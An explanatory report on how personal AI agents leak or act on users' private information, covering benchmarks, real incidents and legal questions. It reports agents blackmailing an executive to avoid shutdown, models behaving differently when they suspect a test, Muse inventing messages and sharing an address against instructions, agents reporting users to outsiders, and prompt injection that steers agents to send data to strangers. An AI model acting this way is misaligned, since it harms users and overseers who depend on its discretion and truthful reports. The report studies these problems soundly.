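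The high country score is not very surprising, because place names seem to have remained in the messages and anyone writing in Portuguese was probably Brazilian. The gender score is better evidence of inference, since the filter was supposed to remove direct statements of gender. For age, the model barely beat a simpler statistical method, which scored 0.48.

The model's errors were systematic. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it often treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was male, and fluent English as a sign that they were American. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the errors fit these stereotypes. Inferring personal details from stereotypes reduces privacy for people who match them and gives others a false profile that they may never see.

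### Facts that emerge only in combination

Checking each message for sensitive content misses a sensitive fact that no single message contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions its booking code, and in a third a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal that the user is going to counselling at that clinic on that date. The agent might then include this in a packing list, where it isn't needed.

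Their test, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases like this. A small open model, tested with six memory systems, stated the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases while doing an unrelated task. It did so in 22.9% of cases with the full history and in none without any history. A case counted only if the secret appeared in at least two of three attempts.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the names and codes that linked the sessions, in cases where the service, place and date all remained visible. The share of cases in which the model stated the secret fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another, so the links between records contribute to disclosure as well as their contents. Masking the sensitive details themselves eliminated these disclosures, but with one memory system it also cut the share of tasks the model completed from 20% to 5%.

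The model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks even before these changes, so the percentages may not apply to a current commercial agent. The test also involved no real users, but it does show that records can together reveal a secret even when each looks harmless at the time the system stores it.

### Why careful wording is not enough

Choosing what to say helps people protect their privacy, but it is not enough. In one condition tested by Kaneko and colleagues, a filter that knew each user's true attributes rejected any message that helped narrow down any of them. No real person could screen messages this carefully. The filter reduced leakage from 58% to 47%, but helpfulness fell to 3.0, slightly below the score without memory.

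People also struggle to predict what a model can infer. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 American adults short texts and asked which of eight attributes a model could infer from them. Participants did only a little better than chance. When they were told the answer and rewrote the text to hide it, they succeeded 28% of the time. Most paraphrased the text, which was the least effective method. Making it vaguer worked better. The texts were invented online comments, and people may be better at spotting clues in their own messages.

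An agent's messages can also reveal sensitive information about the user without stating it. If an agent books a hotel for someone with diabetes and asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the person arranging the trip may guess the condition. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested routine messages like this, written by models instructed to protect the user's privacy. Three leading models named the sensitive attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but another model reading only the messages could infer it within three guesses in 16% to 25% of cases.

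## Connectors: how a disclosure travels to people it was not meant for

A user who copies a chatbot's draft into an email has a chance to take things out first. With a connector, the user doesn't need to copy the draft, so they may miss that chance. The connector also gives the agent information the user never typed, and the agent could therefore reveal more information to more people.

### More comes in, and more can go out

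*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on invented office tasks. In one, a community organiser asks the agent to email a foundation requesting a $12,500 grant, using budget figures from a banking tool. The tool returned the organisation's account balances along with those figures, and GPT-5.5 told the foundation that the current account held $5,423.15. The foundation didn't need the balance, and the organiser hadn't mentioned it, so the agent could disclose it only because the tool had supplied it.

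Information can leave through a message, a shared document, a calendar entry or a web form, and also through the pages an agent visits and the links it clicks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a test on live shopping sites in which web agents overshared five times as often through clicks and navigation as through text. If an agent shopping for the employee opens a page of remedies for low mood, the shop has a clue about the employee's health.

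Changing just one of contextual integrity's five parameters can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. Suppose the employee asks the agent to email the company's occupational health nurse in confidence about the depression, so that they can plan a gradual return to work. Now suppose the agent also copies in the manager. The sender, the subject, the type of information and the promise of confidence are all the same, but the employee would consider the added recipient a serious breach. A filter that searches for health information would treat the two emails alike because their text is identical.

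An agent can disclose more than the user's instructions allow. In another of Tamber and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to give only a high-level reason for someone's absence, but it disclosed details of a safehouse and police protection.

### From recognising a bad flow to committing one

Early tests of contextual integrity, of which ConfAIde (2024) is the best known, gave models written scenarios and no tools. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information in 39% of ConfAIde's cases. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this figure does not describe current models.

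A model may correctly answer that a manager should not be told about an illness and still mention it in an email to that manager. *PrivacyLens* (2024) tested for this. It turned 493 privacy norms into short stories and then into records of an agent at work, including the emails and files the agent had already read. The model being tested had to carry out the last step, such as writing the message. Models did worse at following the norms in this step than at answering questions about them. However, the test covered only norms from the United States, and GPT-4 had taken all the earlier steps, so the test could not measure whether a model would have opened fewer files.

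AgentDAM (2025) had agents complete whole tasks on websites and checked whether they used private information the task didn't require. Later tests added a long memory and several connected accounts, both of which matter for a personal agent.

### One memory, many recipients

CIMemories tests models that know a great deal about a user and write to many different people on that user's behalf. It introduced the ten invented profiles that Sharma and colleagues later reused. Each profile is built around three life events, such as a promotion or an affair, and has about 147 attributes across nine areas, including health, money and housing. The model receives the whole profile as memory and writes one message per task, for example to apply for a loan or negotiate a lease. Each user had about 46 usable tasks.

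GPT-5 labelled every attribute for every task ten times in each of three roles, ranging from a person who does not trust organisations with data to one who is largely unconcerned. Mireshghallah and colleagues counted only unanimous labels. In an average task, that left about 7 attributes that the message needed and 84 that it should not contain. They excluded the other 56 or so, on which the labels differed.

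The violation rate is the share of attributes that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. The model attempted every task five times. An attribute counts even if the model revealed it in only one of as many as 230 messages. Completeness is again the share of necessary attributes that the model passed on.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
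| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o revealed the least, partly because it left out more than half of the information its messages needed. But GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both measures, so a model can share more of the necessary information without revealing more unnecessary details.

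The models usually shared information from the right area of life, but in too much detail. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14% of the financial facts it should not have had. The models also gave a benefits coordinator a divorce case number and told a landlord that the tenant's nursing licence was suspended. Similarly, an agent that rightly tells a manager about an illness may add the diagnosis and the medication dose.

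Violations also accumulated as GPT-5 completed more tasks. It had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of a user's attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it attempted each task five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because it leaked different attributes in response to the same prompt. A user who finds nothing inappropriate in one draft therefore can't assume that the next draft will be safe to send.

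Stricter prompts asking for discretion made GPT-5 reveal less of everything, including what the recipient needed. The judge counted an attribute only if the message stated its full value, so hints and partial disclosures were not counted. CIMemories also gives the model no tools, so it measures what a model would write but not whether the message would be sent. Jarin and colleagues' email test with Gemini did include that step.

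### When the recipient writes back

Real recipients ask questions, so in the dialogue extension of CIMemories, Sharma and colleagues replaced the single message with a conversation between two agents. One represents the user, and the other plays the landlord, psychiatrist or loan officer and has its own memory. Pairing each of the ten profiles with the nine others across 49 tasks gives 4,410 dialogues. They tested only open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger models behind commercial agents.

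Leakage, the share of attributes meant to be withheld that a model revealed in one conversation, was low. Averages over six turns ranged from about 1% for the smallest Llama model to 4–5% for a small Qwen model. If a task has about 84 attributes to withhold, as in the original test, that is roughly one to four private facts per conversation, and even one could harm the employee.

The headline threefold rise in leakage between one turn and six comes from one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which went from 1.6% to 4.9%. Leakage rose by 40% in Llama 3.1 8B, from a much lower level, and did not rise in Qwen3-8B-Thinking. Leakage per turn was highest in the first turn or two and then fell, so most of the harm comes early and later turns add less and less.

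Models that shared more of what a task needed also tended to leak more, but not always. Llama 3.1 70B shared about as much necessary information as Qwen3-8B-Thinking (34% against 33%) and leaked a third less (1.5% against 2.2%), so the data don't fully support Sharma and colleagues' claim that the two are "fundamentally coupled". They also report that a privacy instruction reduced leakage by about 60% on average. But in the three models with detailed results, it reduced leakage at six turns by 43% in one and 16% in another, and did not reduce it in the third.

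Training may partly explain why helpful models leak more. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 3,000 examples of office assistance. In one version of the examples, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant without asking, and in the other it asked first. Neither version contained a privacy violation, and both solved the tasks equally well. Models trained on the assistant that didn't ask lost 70% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens on average, and 15% on CIMemories, while models trained to ask first lost almost none.

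Training on sympathetic conversations also cut the PrivacyLens accuracy of two models by 20% and 24%, but hardly changed their scores on general knowledge and on refusing harmful tasks. This is a problem for personal agents because sympathy encourages people to confide and companies advertise initiative, yet training for either can make a model less discreet. The experiments used older models and a narrow kind of training, and a company that also trained for discretion might avoid the problem.

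### As memory grows

A personal agent's memory grows over time, but its work may also become more sensitive, so counting its mistakes would not show whether memory caused them. To separate the two effects, *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) paused an office assistant after every 200 interactions and gave it the same 40 test messages, without letting it store them. The study also gave each message to an assistant with no memory, and counted a violation only if the assistant with memory committed it and the other did not.

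Violations generally increased as harmless material built up in memory, even though nobody attacked these assistants. In a typical case, an assistant at a medical practice has stored one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's records and includes some of them in its reply. As memory grows, a search is more likely to find something relevant from the wrong context. Systems that searched their whole history had violation rates of 30% to 50% on invented office records, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%.

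Those rates overstate the everyday risk. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose test messages that had already caused problems in a pilot, and they also counted outdated facts and promises the assistant had no authority to make as violations. A human check confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-caused violations the AI judge had flagged in a sample. The upward trend is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the judge's errors did not seem to depend on how much was in memory, and randomly chosen messages showed the same rise at lower rates.

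### Current agents with connected accounts

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic of these tests in *AgentCIScope*. They gave 12 agents, built on recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, access to working replicas of Gmail, Google Docs, Slack, WhatsApp and seven other services, filled with invented data. In one of the 936 tasks, a recruiter asks for an email updating a manager on job candidates. GPT-6 Astra found a background check in the connected accounts and told the manager about a candidate's criminal record from 2017.

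Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks. The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own agent software to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5's share was higher, at 43.6%, when it ran in different agent software, OpenClaw.

Guo and colleagues kept a task only if another agent had already leaked in it. They also worded the requests to encourage leaks without asking for anything private, for example by asking for a complete summary or for the exact wording of a source. People do make such requests, but not every time. The results therefore don't show that today's agents leak in a third or more of ordinary tasks.

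Agents leaked credit card details in 17% of cases and US social security numbers in 29%, but booking details in 77% and personal preferences in 85%. They were more careful with health records than with general personal data, and they leaked most often from calendars. The employee's diagnosis may therefore be safer than the weekly therapy appointment in their calendar, from which a colleague could infer much the same thing.

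The percentages in these studies count different things, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean a less discreet agent:

| Study | What the percentage counts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Attributes revealed wrongly at least once, over all tasks and five attempts | 15% to 69% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Inappropriate attributes revealed in one conversation | About 1% to 5% |
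| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with any leak, among tasks chosen because another agent leaked | 32.5% to 94.4% |

### Who decides what is inappropriate?

Models supplied most of the labels in these tests, so the tests may measure disagreement between models rather than breaches of human norms. GPT-5's unanimity across three roles is weaker evidence than agreement among three people. GPT-5 was also among the models that CIMemories tested, and it may have had an advantage because the labels reflected its own judgement. Mireshghallah and colleagues reply that in earlier studies models either agreed with people about privacy or were stricter. If models are stricter, some of the recorded violations would not bother anyone.

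Guo and colleagues had a human check 157 attributes that their labels marked as protected, and the checker agreed with 94% of them. The disagreements included some of a hotel guest's preferences, which the checker thought staff could properly receive because they allow better service. Personal preferences were the most frequently leaked type of information, so part of that 85% may be appropriate sharing.

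People do not always agree with one another either. Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people whether agents' messages leaked sensitive information, and two people judging the same message agreed 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.56. Four AI judges scored 0.47 with one another when working alone, and 0.71 when they could read people's judgements of similar messages. Models are therefore a somewhat worse guide than people, but using people instead would not produce a single correct answer. Users could settle some disputed cases by saying what they want, although the safehouse example shows that an agent may not comply.

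The invented profiles are also unrepresentative of real users, since they describe ten people with three major life events each, and an ordinary mailbox contains far more newsletters than sensitive messages. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many CIMemories entries make sense only alongside others, and that the public version lacks many of its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Researchers have good reason to invent their data, because publishing what real users confided would violate those users' privacy.

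Al-Tawaha and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also using real staff emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, which later became public. Violation rates were lower on these emails, at roughly 5% to 15%, but they still rose as memory grew. This supports using the invented tests to compare agents and to find what makes leakage worse, although none of these tests can measure how likely a leak is for the employee this week.

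### A small risk, repeated

An agent may carry out dozens of tasks a month, so even a rare mistake can become likely over time. If each task independently had a 2% chance of a bad disclosure, the chance of completing 50 tasks without one would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one would be about 64%. The 2% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the rate in ordinary use. In general, for n independent tasks with a risk p per task, the chance of at least one bad disclosure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

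Tasks may not be independent, because they share the same agent, memory and recipients. Suppose four users in five have nothing in memory that could leak, while the fifth has a badly filed diagnosis and a 10% risk per task. The average risk is still 2% per task, but after 50 tasks only about 20% of users have had a leak. All of them have the badly filed diagnosis, and most have probably had several leaks. The risk can also grow as memory gets longer. If it rose gradually from 2% to 4% over the 50 tasks, the chance of at least one leak would be about 78%.

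Leaks accumulated more slowly than independent risks would predict in one test and faster in another. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks on the first run. If every run of every task had carried that risk independently, 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs, but only 46% did, because some tasks reliably caused leaks and others rarely did. In CIMemories, GPT-5's leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It would have reached only about 4% if each new task had added the same risk. Some of the later tasks were probably more likely to prompt oversharing. Repeating a familiar task may thus add less risk than the simple formula predicts, while giving the agent new tasks and new recipients may add more.

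### Hostile text

The leaks described so far were accidental, but someone can also cause one deliberately. Language models do not reliably separate the text they are given to read from the instructions they should follow, so a stranger's email or web page can influence what an agent does. This is most dangerous when an agent combines private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel, because the content can direct the agent to send the data to the stranger. A mailbox that the agent can both read and send from supplies all three, since anyone can write to it. Memory can delay the effect. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent may store hostile text in one session and act on it weeks later in another. In a case that Mireshghallah and colleagues cite, Johann Rehberger described a flaw in the coding agent Amp Code in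 August 2025. The flaw let hostile text make the agent run arbitrary commands, which could include sending files elsewhere, and Rehberger reported that it had been fixed. A fix like this blocks only one route. Running a task without private data, without untrusted content or without an outgoing channel also protects against routes that nobody has found yet.

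## Action rights: what an agent does with what it was told

An agent passes information on when someone else learns it from the agent, and acts on information when it does something it would not otherwise have done. If the employee's agent emails the manager about the depression, it has passed the remark on. If it recommends an easier project because of the remark, it has acted on it, even though nobody else has learned anything. A filter that looks for private facts in outgoing messages could catch the email but would miss the recommendation.

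Actions also differ in whose purpose they serve. Wanted help is what the user asked for or would approve if they saw it, such as a short email with the dates of the absence. Unwanted help still serves the user's task, but in a way the user would have rejected. An agent acts against the user when it pursues an end the user opposes. Most public incidents so far have involved unwanted help, while the evidence of agents acting against people comes mainly from staged tests.

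### The keyboard sale

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. The task suited Muse, which Meta had advertised as able to "negotiate on their behalf", according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

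Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), summarising a Guardian investigation, gives the buyer's side. A man called Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and got an immediate yes. The two sides agreed a price, and Usman received an address. Several hours later he arrived at the building with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was there, and got the reply "yep I'm here!" Nobody came down. He left after 20 minutes, and an hour later he received an apology saying the seller had been "tied up".

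Robb had written none of this and did not know that Usman existed. His own first message went out 24 hours later. Muse had taken several separate steps in his name:

| What Muse did | Information it used | What Robb had expected |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed that the keyboard was for sale | The listing | This was the job |
| Accepted an offer | The listing and the buyer's bid | A question to him first |
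| Sent the address | The pickup location he had entered | A question to him first |
| Wrote that he was at home | None, and it was false | Nothing of the kind |
| Apologised for having been busy | None, and it was invented | Nothing of the kind |

The cause of the disclosure was disputed at first. Lellouche (2026) reported in *Muse, l'agent IA de Meta, est accusé d'avoir invité un inconnu* that a Meta official doubted Robb's version. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse might have overstepped its permissions or might already have been authorised. It turned out that Muse had been authorised. Robb told Grantham-Philips that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse onto his Marketplace profile. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before giving out his address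 or accepting an offer.

Sharing the address is the hardest step to judge. Pickup addresses are meant for buyers, and a human friend selling the keyboard would also have shared it once Robb had agreed to a time. Under contextual integrity, the sender, recipient, subject and type of information were all acceptable, and only the condition, Robb's agreement, was missing. The permission covered whether Muse could send messages on Marketplace, but gave Robb no way to require his agreement first.

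The message about being at home would have been false whatever permissions Muse had been given. Muse seems to have written what a seller would normally write at that point, and a family who had given no permission for anything was left standing in the street. Robb thought it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

Two later errors had a different cause, because Robb had given explicit instructions. For another item, Muse suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the mistake to Grantham-Philips. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* reports Robb's account that he told Muse to stop sharing his address, then tested it with friends, and it shared the address again. The messages don't show whether Muse lost track of the instruction, which would make this unwanted help from an unreliable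 assistant, or weighed the instruction and overrode it to complete the sale, which would be closer to acting against him. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider using it again.

### The bank balances on Slack

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, connected his bank account to a Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In early October 2026 he wrote that the bot had posted his personal balances to his company's Slack under Mac's name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the post as a "monthly financial audit" in the executives' channel. It itemised Mac's spending on a home gym in a barn, including the drains for the septic tank. When Mac confronted the bot, it took the blame and offered to delete the post.

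Mac may well have wanted an audit of his spending, but it went to the wrong recipient. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, connects the error with agents that shared one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a brief Ukrainian round-up, attributes it to confusion between chat names. Both could be right. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises that a user's bots share a cloud computer, where they sign in to the user's tools and return only when something needs approval. Someone who connects one bot to a bank account and another to the office chat may therefore have given each bot access to both, and a mistaken channel name is then enough to leak the bank data.

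When an agent posts private information as the user, it makes it look as if the user chose to share it. An ordinary data leak does not cause this harm, because when a company loses customers' bank details, everyone knows that the customers did not publish them. Mac's colleagues saw a message from Mac, which would have looked to them like an odd self-disclosure. Similarly, if the employee's agent sent the manager an account of the depression, the manager would believe that the employee had chosen to confide, even if the message was later deleted, and might reply or bring it up in conversation.

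### Errors that reveal nothing

Agents also take unwanted actions that involve no private information. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Matt Smith, an investor, gave an agent a photograph of a shopping list and received 72 eggs. The agent first guessed that it had misread the line for eggs, but when Smith replied that the list had no such line, it could give no reason. It had described the eggs as being in the cart that Smith checked out, so he apparently completed the order without noticing four cartons of 18. InternetUA describes a woman who asked an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent used the refund to buy one without asking for the usual confirmation.

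Much of the trouble in these cases is plain unreliability, which matters for disclosure because an agent that adds eggs for no reason could also add a sentence about an illness. The cases also show that an agent's apology is limited evidence of why it acted. Smith's agent gave a false explanation and then withdrew it, so Muse's written admission that it had never asked for consent does not reliably explain why it did not ask.

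These stories don't show how often the problem occurs, because the cases that reach the press are those somebody found funny or frightening enough to post. The Guardian reported 3 million downloads of Muse within weeks of its release. Internal reports are somewhat better evidence that the problem affects more than a few reviewers. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), based on posts inside Meta, describes Muse reading encrypted personal messages, inventing information about purchases, and sending users chats that seemed to be meant for other people.

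CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, relays reporting in which sources at several banks indicated that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. A bank sees the login and the transaction but normally not what the customer typed to the agent, so unless the customer complains, it has no good way to tell whether the agent went beyond its task.

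### An affair as leverage

The best-known tests of agents acting against people come from Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several companies into simulated offices. In the main scenario, the model managed email at an invented firm and had the goal of promoting American industry. It learned from the messages that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair with a colleague and intended to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it. The model could then write emails, and the researchers counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson called off the replacement.

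Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models did not blackmail anyone. An explicit instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage lowered the rates, but not to zero.

The model learned of Johnson's affair from a mailbox it had permission to read, not from anything he had confided, and it could use what it found because it also had permission to send email. It threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson complied. If he did, nobody else would learn of it, so a test that counted only leaked facts would have recorded a successful blackmail as discreet behaviour.

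The researchers acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. They placed the affair and the shutdown close together among a few emails, and they removed milder options until blackmail was one of the few ways left for the model to keep its position. They knew of no such case in real use. Models may also notice that a situation is contrived. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test.

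That difference makes both high and low scores hard to interpret. The high rates come from 2025 models in a scenario built to produce them, so they can't be used to estimate the danger to someone whose agent is rescheduling a dentist's appointment. A newer model that scores zero may have become safer, or better at recognising a famous test. To tell which, researchers would need more varied scenarios that were not in the model's training data.

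Demonstrations outside the laboratories are rarer and less controlled. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) describes Cass, an autonomous agent in an experiment by the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry. The experiment involved one agent in an arranged situation, so it adds an example to Anthropic's experiments but doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

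### Agents that report their users

An agent may also act against its user for reasons many people would respect. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which users were doing something gravely wrong. The model had access to a command line, and its prompt encouraged it to take initiative. It frequently acted on its own, locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it reported a company that appeared to have falsified a clinical trial.

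In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) staged misconduct in a range of workplaces, gave agents an ordinary task, and measured how often they alerted outsiders. The rate varied widely between model families. A prompt urging the agent to act morally raised it substantially. A more complex task lowered it, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent something else to do. The behaviour therefore depends a good deal on the agent's setup, and a user would have trouble predicting it.

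The case for allowing such reports is strongest when other people are in danger. An accountant or a nurse who discovered the falsified trial would have a duty to the patients as well as to the employer, and an agent that kept formatting the tables would be helping the fraud. A rule of absolute loyalty would also make agents attractive to people who could not find a human accomplice.

An agent deciding whether to report wrongdoing sees only the files it has opened. What looks like falsified data may be a training exercise, a correction documented elsewhere, or planted evidence, and the agent usually cannot ask a colleague. When wrongdoing is rare, even a low error rate can make most reports false. Suppose, hypothetically, that one task in 1,000 involves serious wrongdoing, and that an agent reports 90% of those cases and wrongly reports 1% of the innocent ones. In 1,000 tasks it would make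 about 0.9 correct reports and 10 false ones, so about eleven in twelve accusations would be wrong. With wrongdoing this rare, true reports would outnumber false ones only if the agent wrongly reported fewer than about one in 1,100 innocent tasks.

People who know that an agent may report them will also tell it less, including the many who have done nothing wrong but are ashamed of something. An agent can instead tell the user what it has found and refuse to continue. This leaves the victims of a determined fraudster unprotected, but it accuses nobody falsely and leaves the decision with someone who can be held responsible for it. That seems the better default, given present evidence of how unstable agents' reporting behaviour is. Reports that a company itself makes to the police or to relatives raise different questions, because they follow from a policy the company has chosen.

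### Raising an old subject unasked

An agent can also use an old disclosure in a less dramatic way, by treating the user differently. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) asked when a companion chatbot should use what it remembers. They interviewed 14 users of companions and role-play characters, eight of them specifically about memory.

Many of the complaints were about accurate memories. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was all right, because she had been low two days earlier. Another user asked for something iced on a hot day and got a reminder to avoid cold drinks. A third had deliberately opened a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal problem brought into it. That user thought a passing mood should be kept for a week at most, or not at all.

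Some companions had also changed how they advised people. One inferred from a user's frequent disclosures that she wanted a listener more than guidance, and she objected that she did not need it to be a listener. Her disclosures had changed the help she received, and she could object only because the change was noticeable. If the employee's agent had begun to recommend smaller ambitions after the depressive episode, the employee could have missed the change because each suggestion would have seemed reasonable.

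Users were also annoyed when information they had supplied on purpose made no difference, and several described a well-chosen reminder as a sign of care, so an agent that forgot everything would not have satisfied them.

Guo, He and Quan used the interviews to write a prompt, Reconsider, that has the model ask five questions about each remembered item. It asks whether the item is still true and about the right person, whether the user permits this use, whether the answer would be worse without it, why it should be mentioned now, and how much can be concluded from it. One bad night, for example, is weak evidence about someone's personality. The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, states it, or asks permission without revealing the content.

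The researchers separate permission to keep a fact, permission to use it, and permission to mention it. A user who says "don't bring this up again" has withdrawn permission to mention the fact and probably permission to use it. The researchers argue that a system should not treat the request as permission to keep using the fact covertly. Covert use remains possible with ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control, since the source of the fact stays in place.

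The benefits of the Reconsider prompt are uncertain. Five models answered 80 invented scenarios with and without it, and two other models judged the 400 pairs of answers. One judge preferred the answers with Reconsider in 36.5% of pairs and those without in 21.3%, and could not decide on the rest. For the other judge, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. No human users compared the answers. Another test, on two of the models, compared the full prompt with a version that kept its general advice on conversation but left out the parts about memory. The full prompt led by only 6 to 8 percentage points, so much of the gain may have come from the general advice.

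In one case, a user who had finished a dreaded exam asked for a way to celebrate. The ordinary reply suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, and so brought up both. With Reconsider, the reply mentioned only that the tension could now ease. In another case, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and Reconsider led the model to decline to guess what it was. The model knew of two likely worries and could have asked which one the user meant, so its restraint made the answer less kind. The prompt also leaves every remembered fact in the model's context, so it cannot guarantee that an item marked "ignore" has no influence.

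### What the remark about depression permits

The employee with the depressive episode has given the agent a request for an email, whatever standing permissions apply to the mailbox and calendar, and a fact about their health. Going through the possible actions suggests that the fact permits very little by itself, even though the employee volunteered it and would presumably like to be looked after.

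| Possible action | Effect of the disclosure |
|---|---|
| Write the email promptly and keep it short | Permits it, as a way of doing what the employee asked |
| Name the depression in the email | Does not permit it, since the manager needs only the dates |
| Cancel the week's meetings | Gives a reason to offer, but colleagues would notice |
| Book a doctor's appointment | Gives a reason to offer, but the clinic would learn something new |
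| Tell a relative or the personnel office | Does not permit it |
| Ask in March how the depression is, during a question about tax | Does not permit it |
| Recommend a less demanding job in March | Gives a reason to ask whether the episode should count |

The agent can use the remark to decide how to do the task for which the employee mentioned it. It needs a separate request or agreement from the employee for anything that reaches another person or outlasts the task. Broad technical permission is a poor substitute, as Robb's case shows. Permission to use Marketplace covered sending the address, just as permission to write to the calendar would cover cancelling every meeting.

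A strict reading can burden the user, because an employee too unwell to work may also be too unwell to answer questions about each meeting. A long-standing human assistant would probably clear the week and be thanked for it. But such an assistant knows which meetings matter and what colleagues will infer from the cancellations, and can take the blame afterwards. An agent can offer nearly the same help by preparing the cancellations and asking about them all in a single question.

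The March recommendation is harder to police, because the agent can make it without sending anything. The depression could be relevant to a choice of job, and the employee might be glad of the reminder. But the agent has to say that it is taking the depression into account, rather than just soften its advice, for the employee to be able to object that a bereavement caused it and that it has no bearing on the matter. A developer could test for this effect by asking the agent the same question with and without the old remark and comparing the answers, but individual users cannot do this routinely.

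This all assumes that the agent works for the employee. If the employer provides it, the employer may have written its instructions and may be entitled to read its records, so an employee who makes the same remark to it is, in effect, making it at work.

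## Companies and courts as recipients

Even if an agent kept the employee's depression out of every email and calendar entry, other people might still learn of it. The company that runs the agent also receives the remark, and a court can order the company or the employee to hand over records they have kept. If the employee later sued over being dismissed during sick leave, the employer's lawyers might well ask for the conversation.

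Secondary use means using information for a purpose other than the one for which the person gave it. The employee mentioned the depression to get an email written, so training a model on the remark, using it to choose an advertisement and presenting it as evidence are all secondary uses.

### Confidentiality and privilege

Confidentiality is a duty not to tell. Legal privilege is a right to keep something out of court. A friend may promise to keep a secret and mean it, but a court can still order the friend to testify. Doctors, lawyers and AI companies differ on both:

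| Recipient | Duty not to tell | Right to keep it out of court |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A professional duty, with exceptions such as some threats to other people | Varies in the United States. Many states protect what patients say, while federal courts protect psychotherapy but not medical care in general |
| Lawyer | A professional duty with narrow exceptions | Covers confidential communications made to get legal advice |
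| AI company | Whatever its policies, its contracts and data protection law require | No recognised privilege of its own |

A privilege belongs to the patient or client, who can give it up. People who sue over psychological harm usually give up part of it, because the other side is entitled to test the claim.

### What companies may do with a conversation

The law professor Theodore Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, help pages and settings of five consumer assistants between 1 and 23 February 2026. All five trained on consumer chats unless the user opted out, and all five allowed people to read some of those chats. The comparison covers what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

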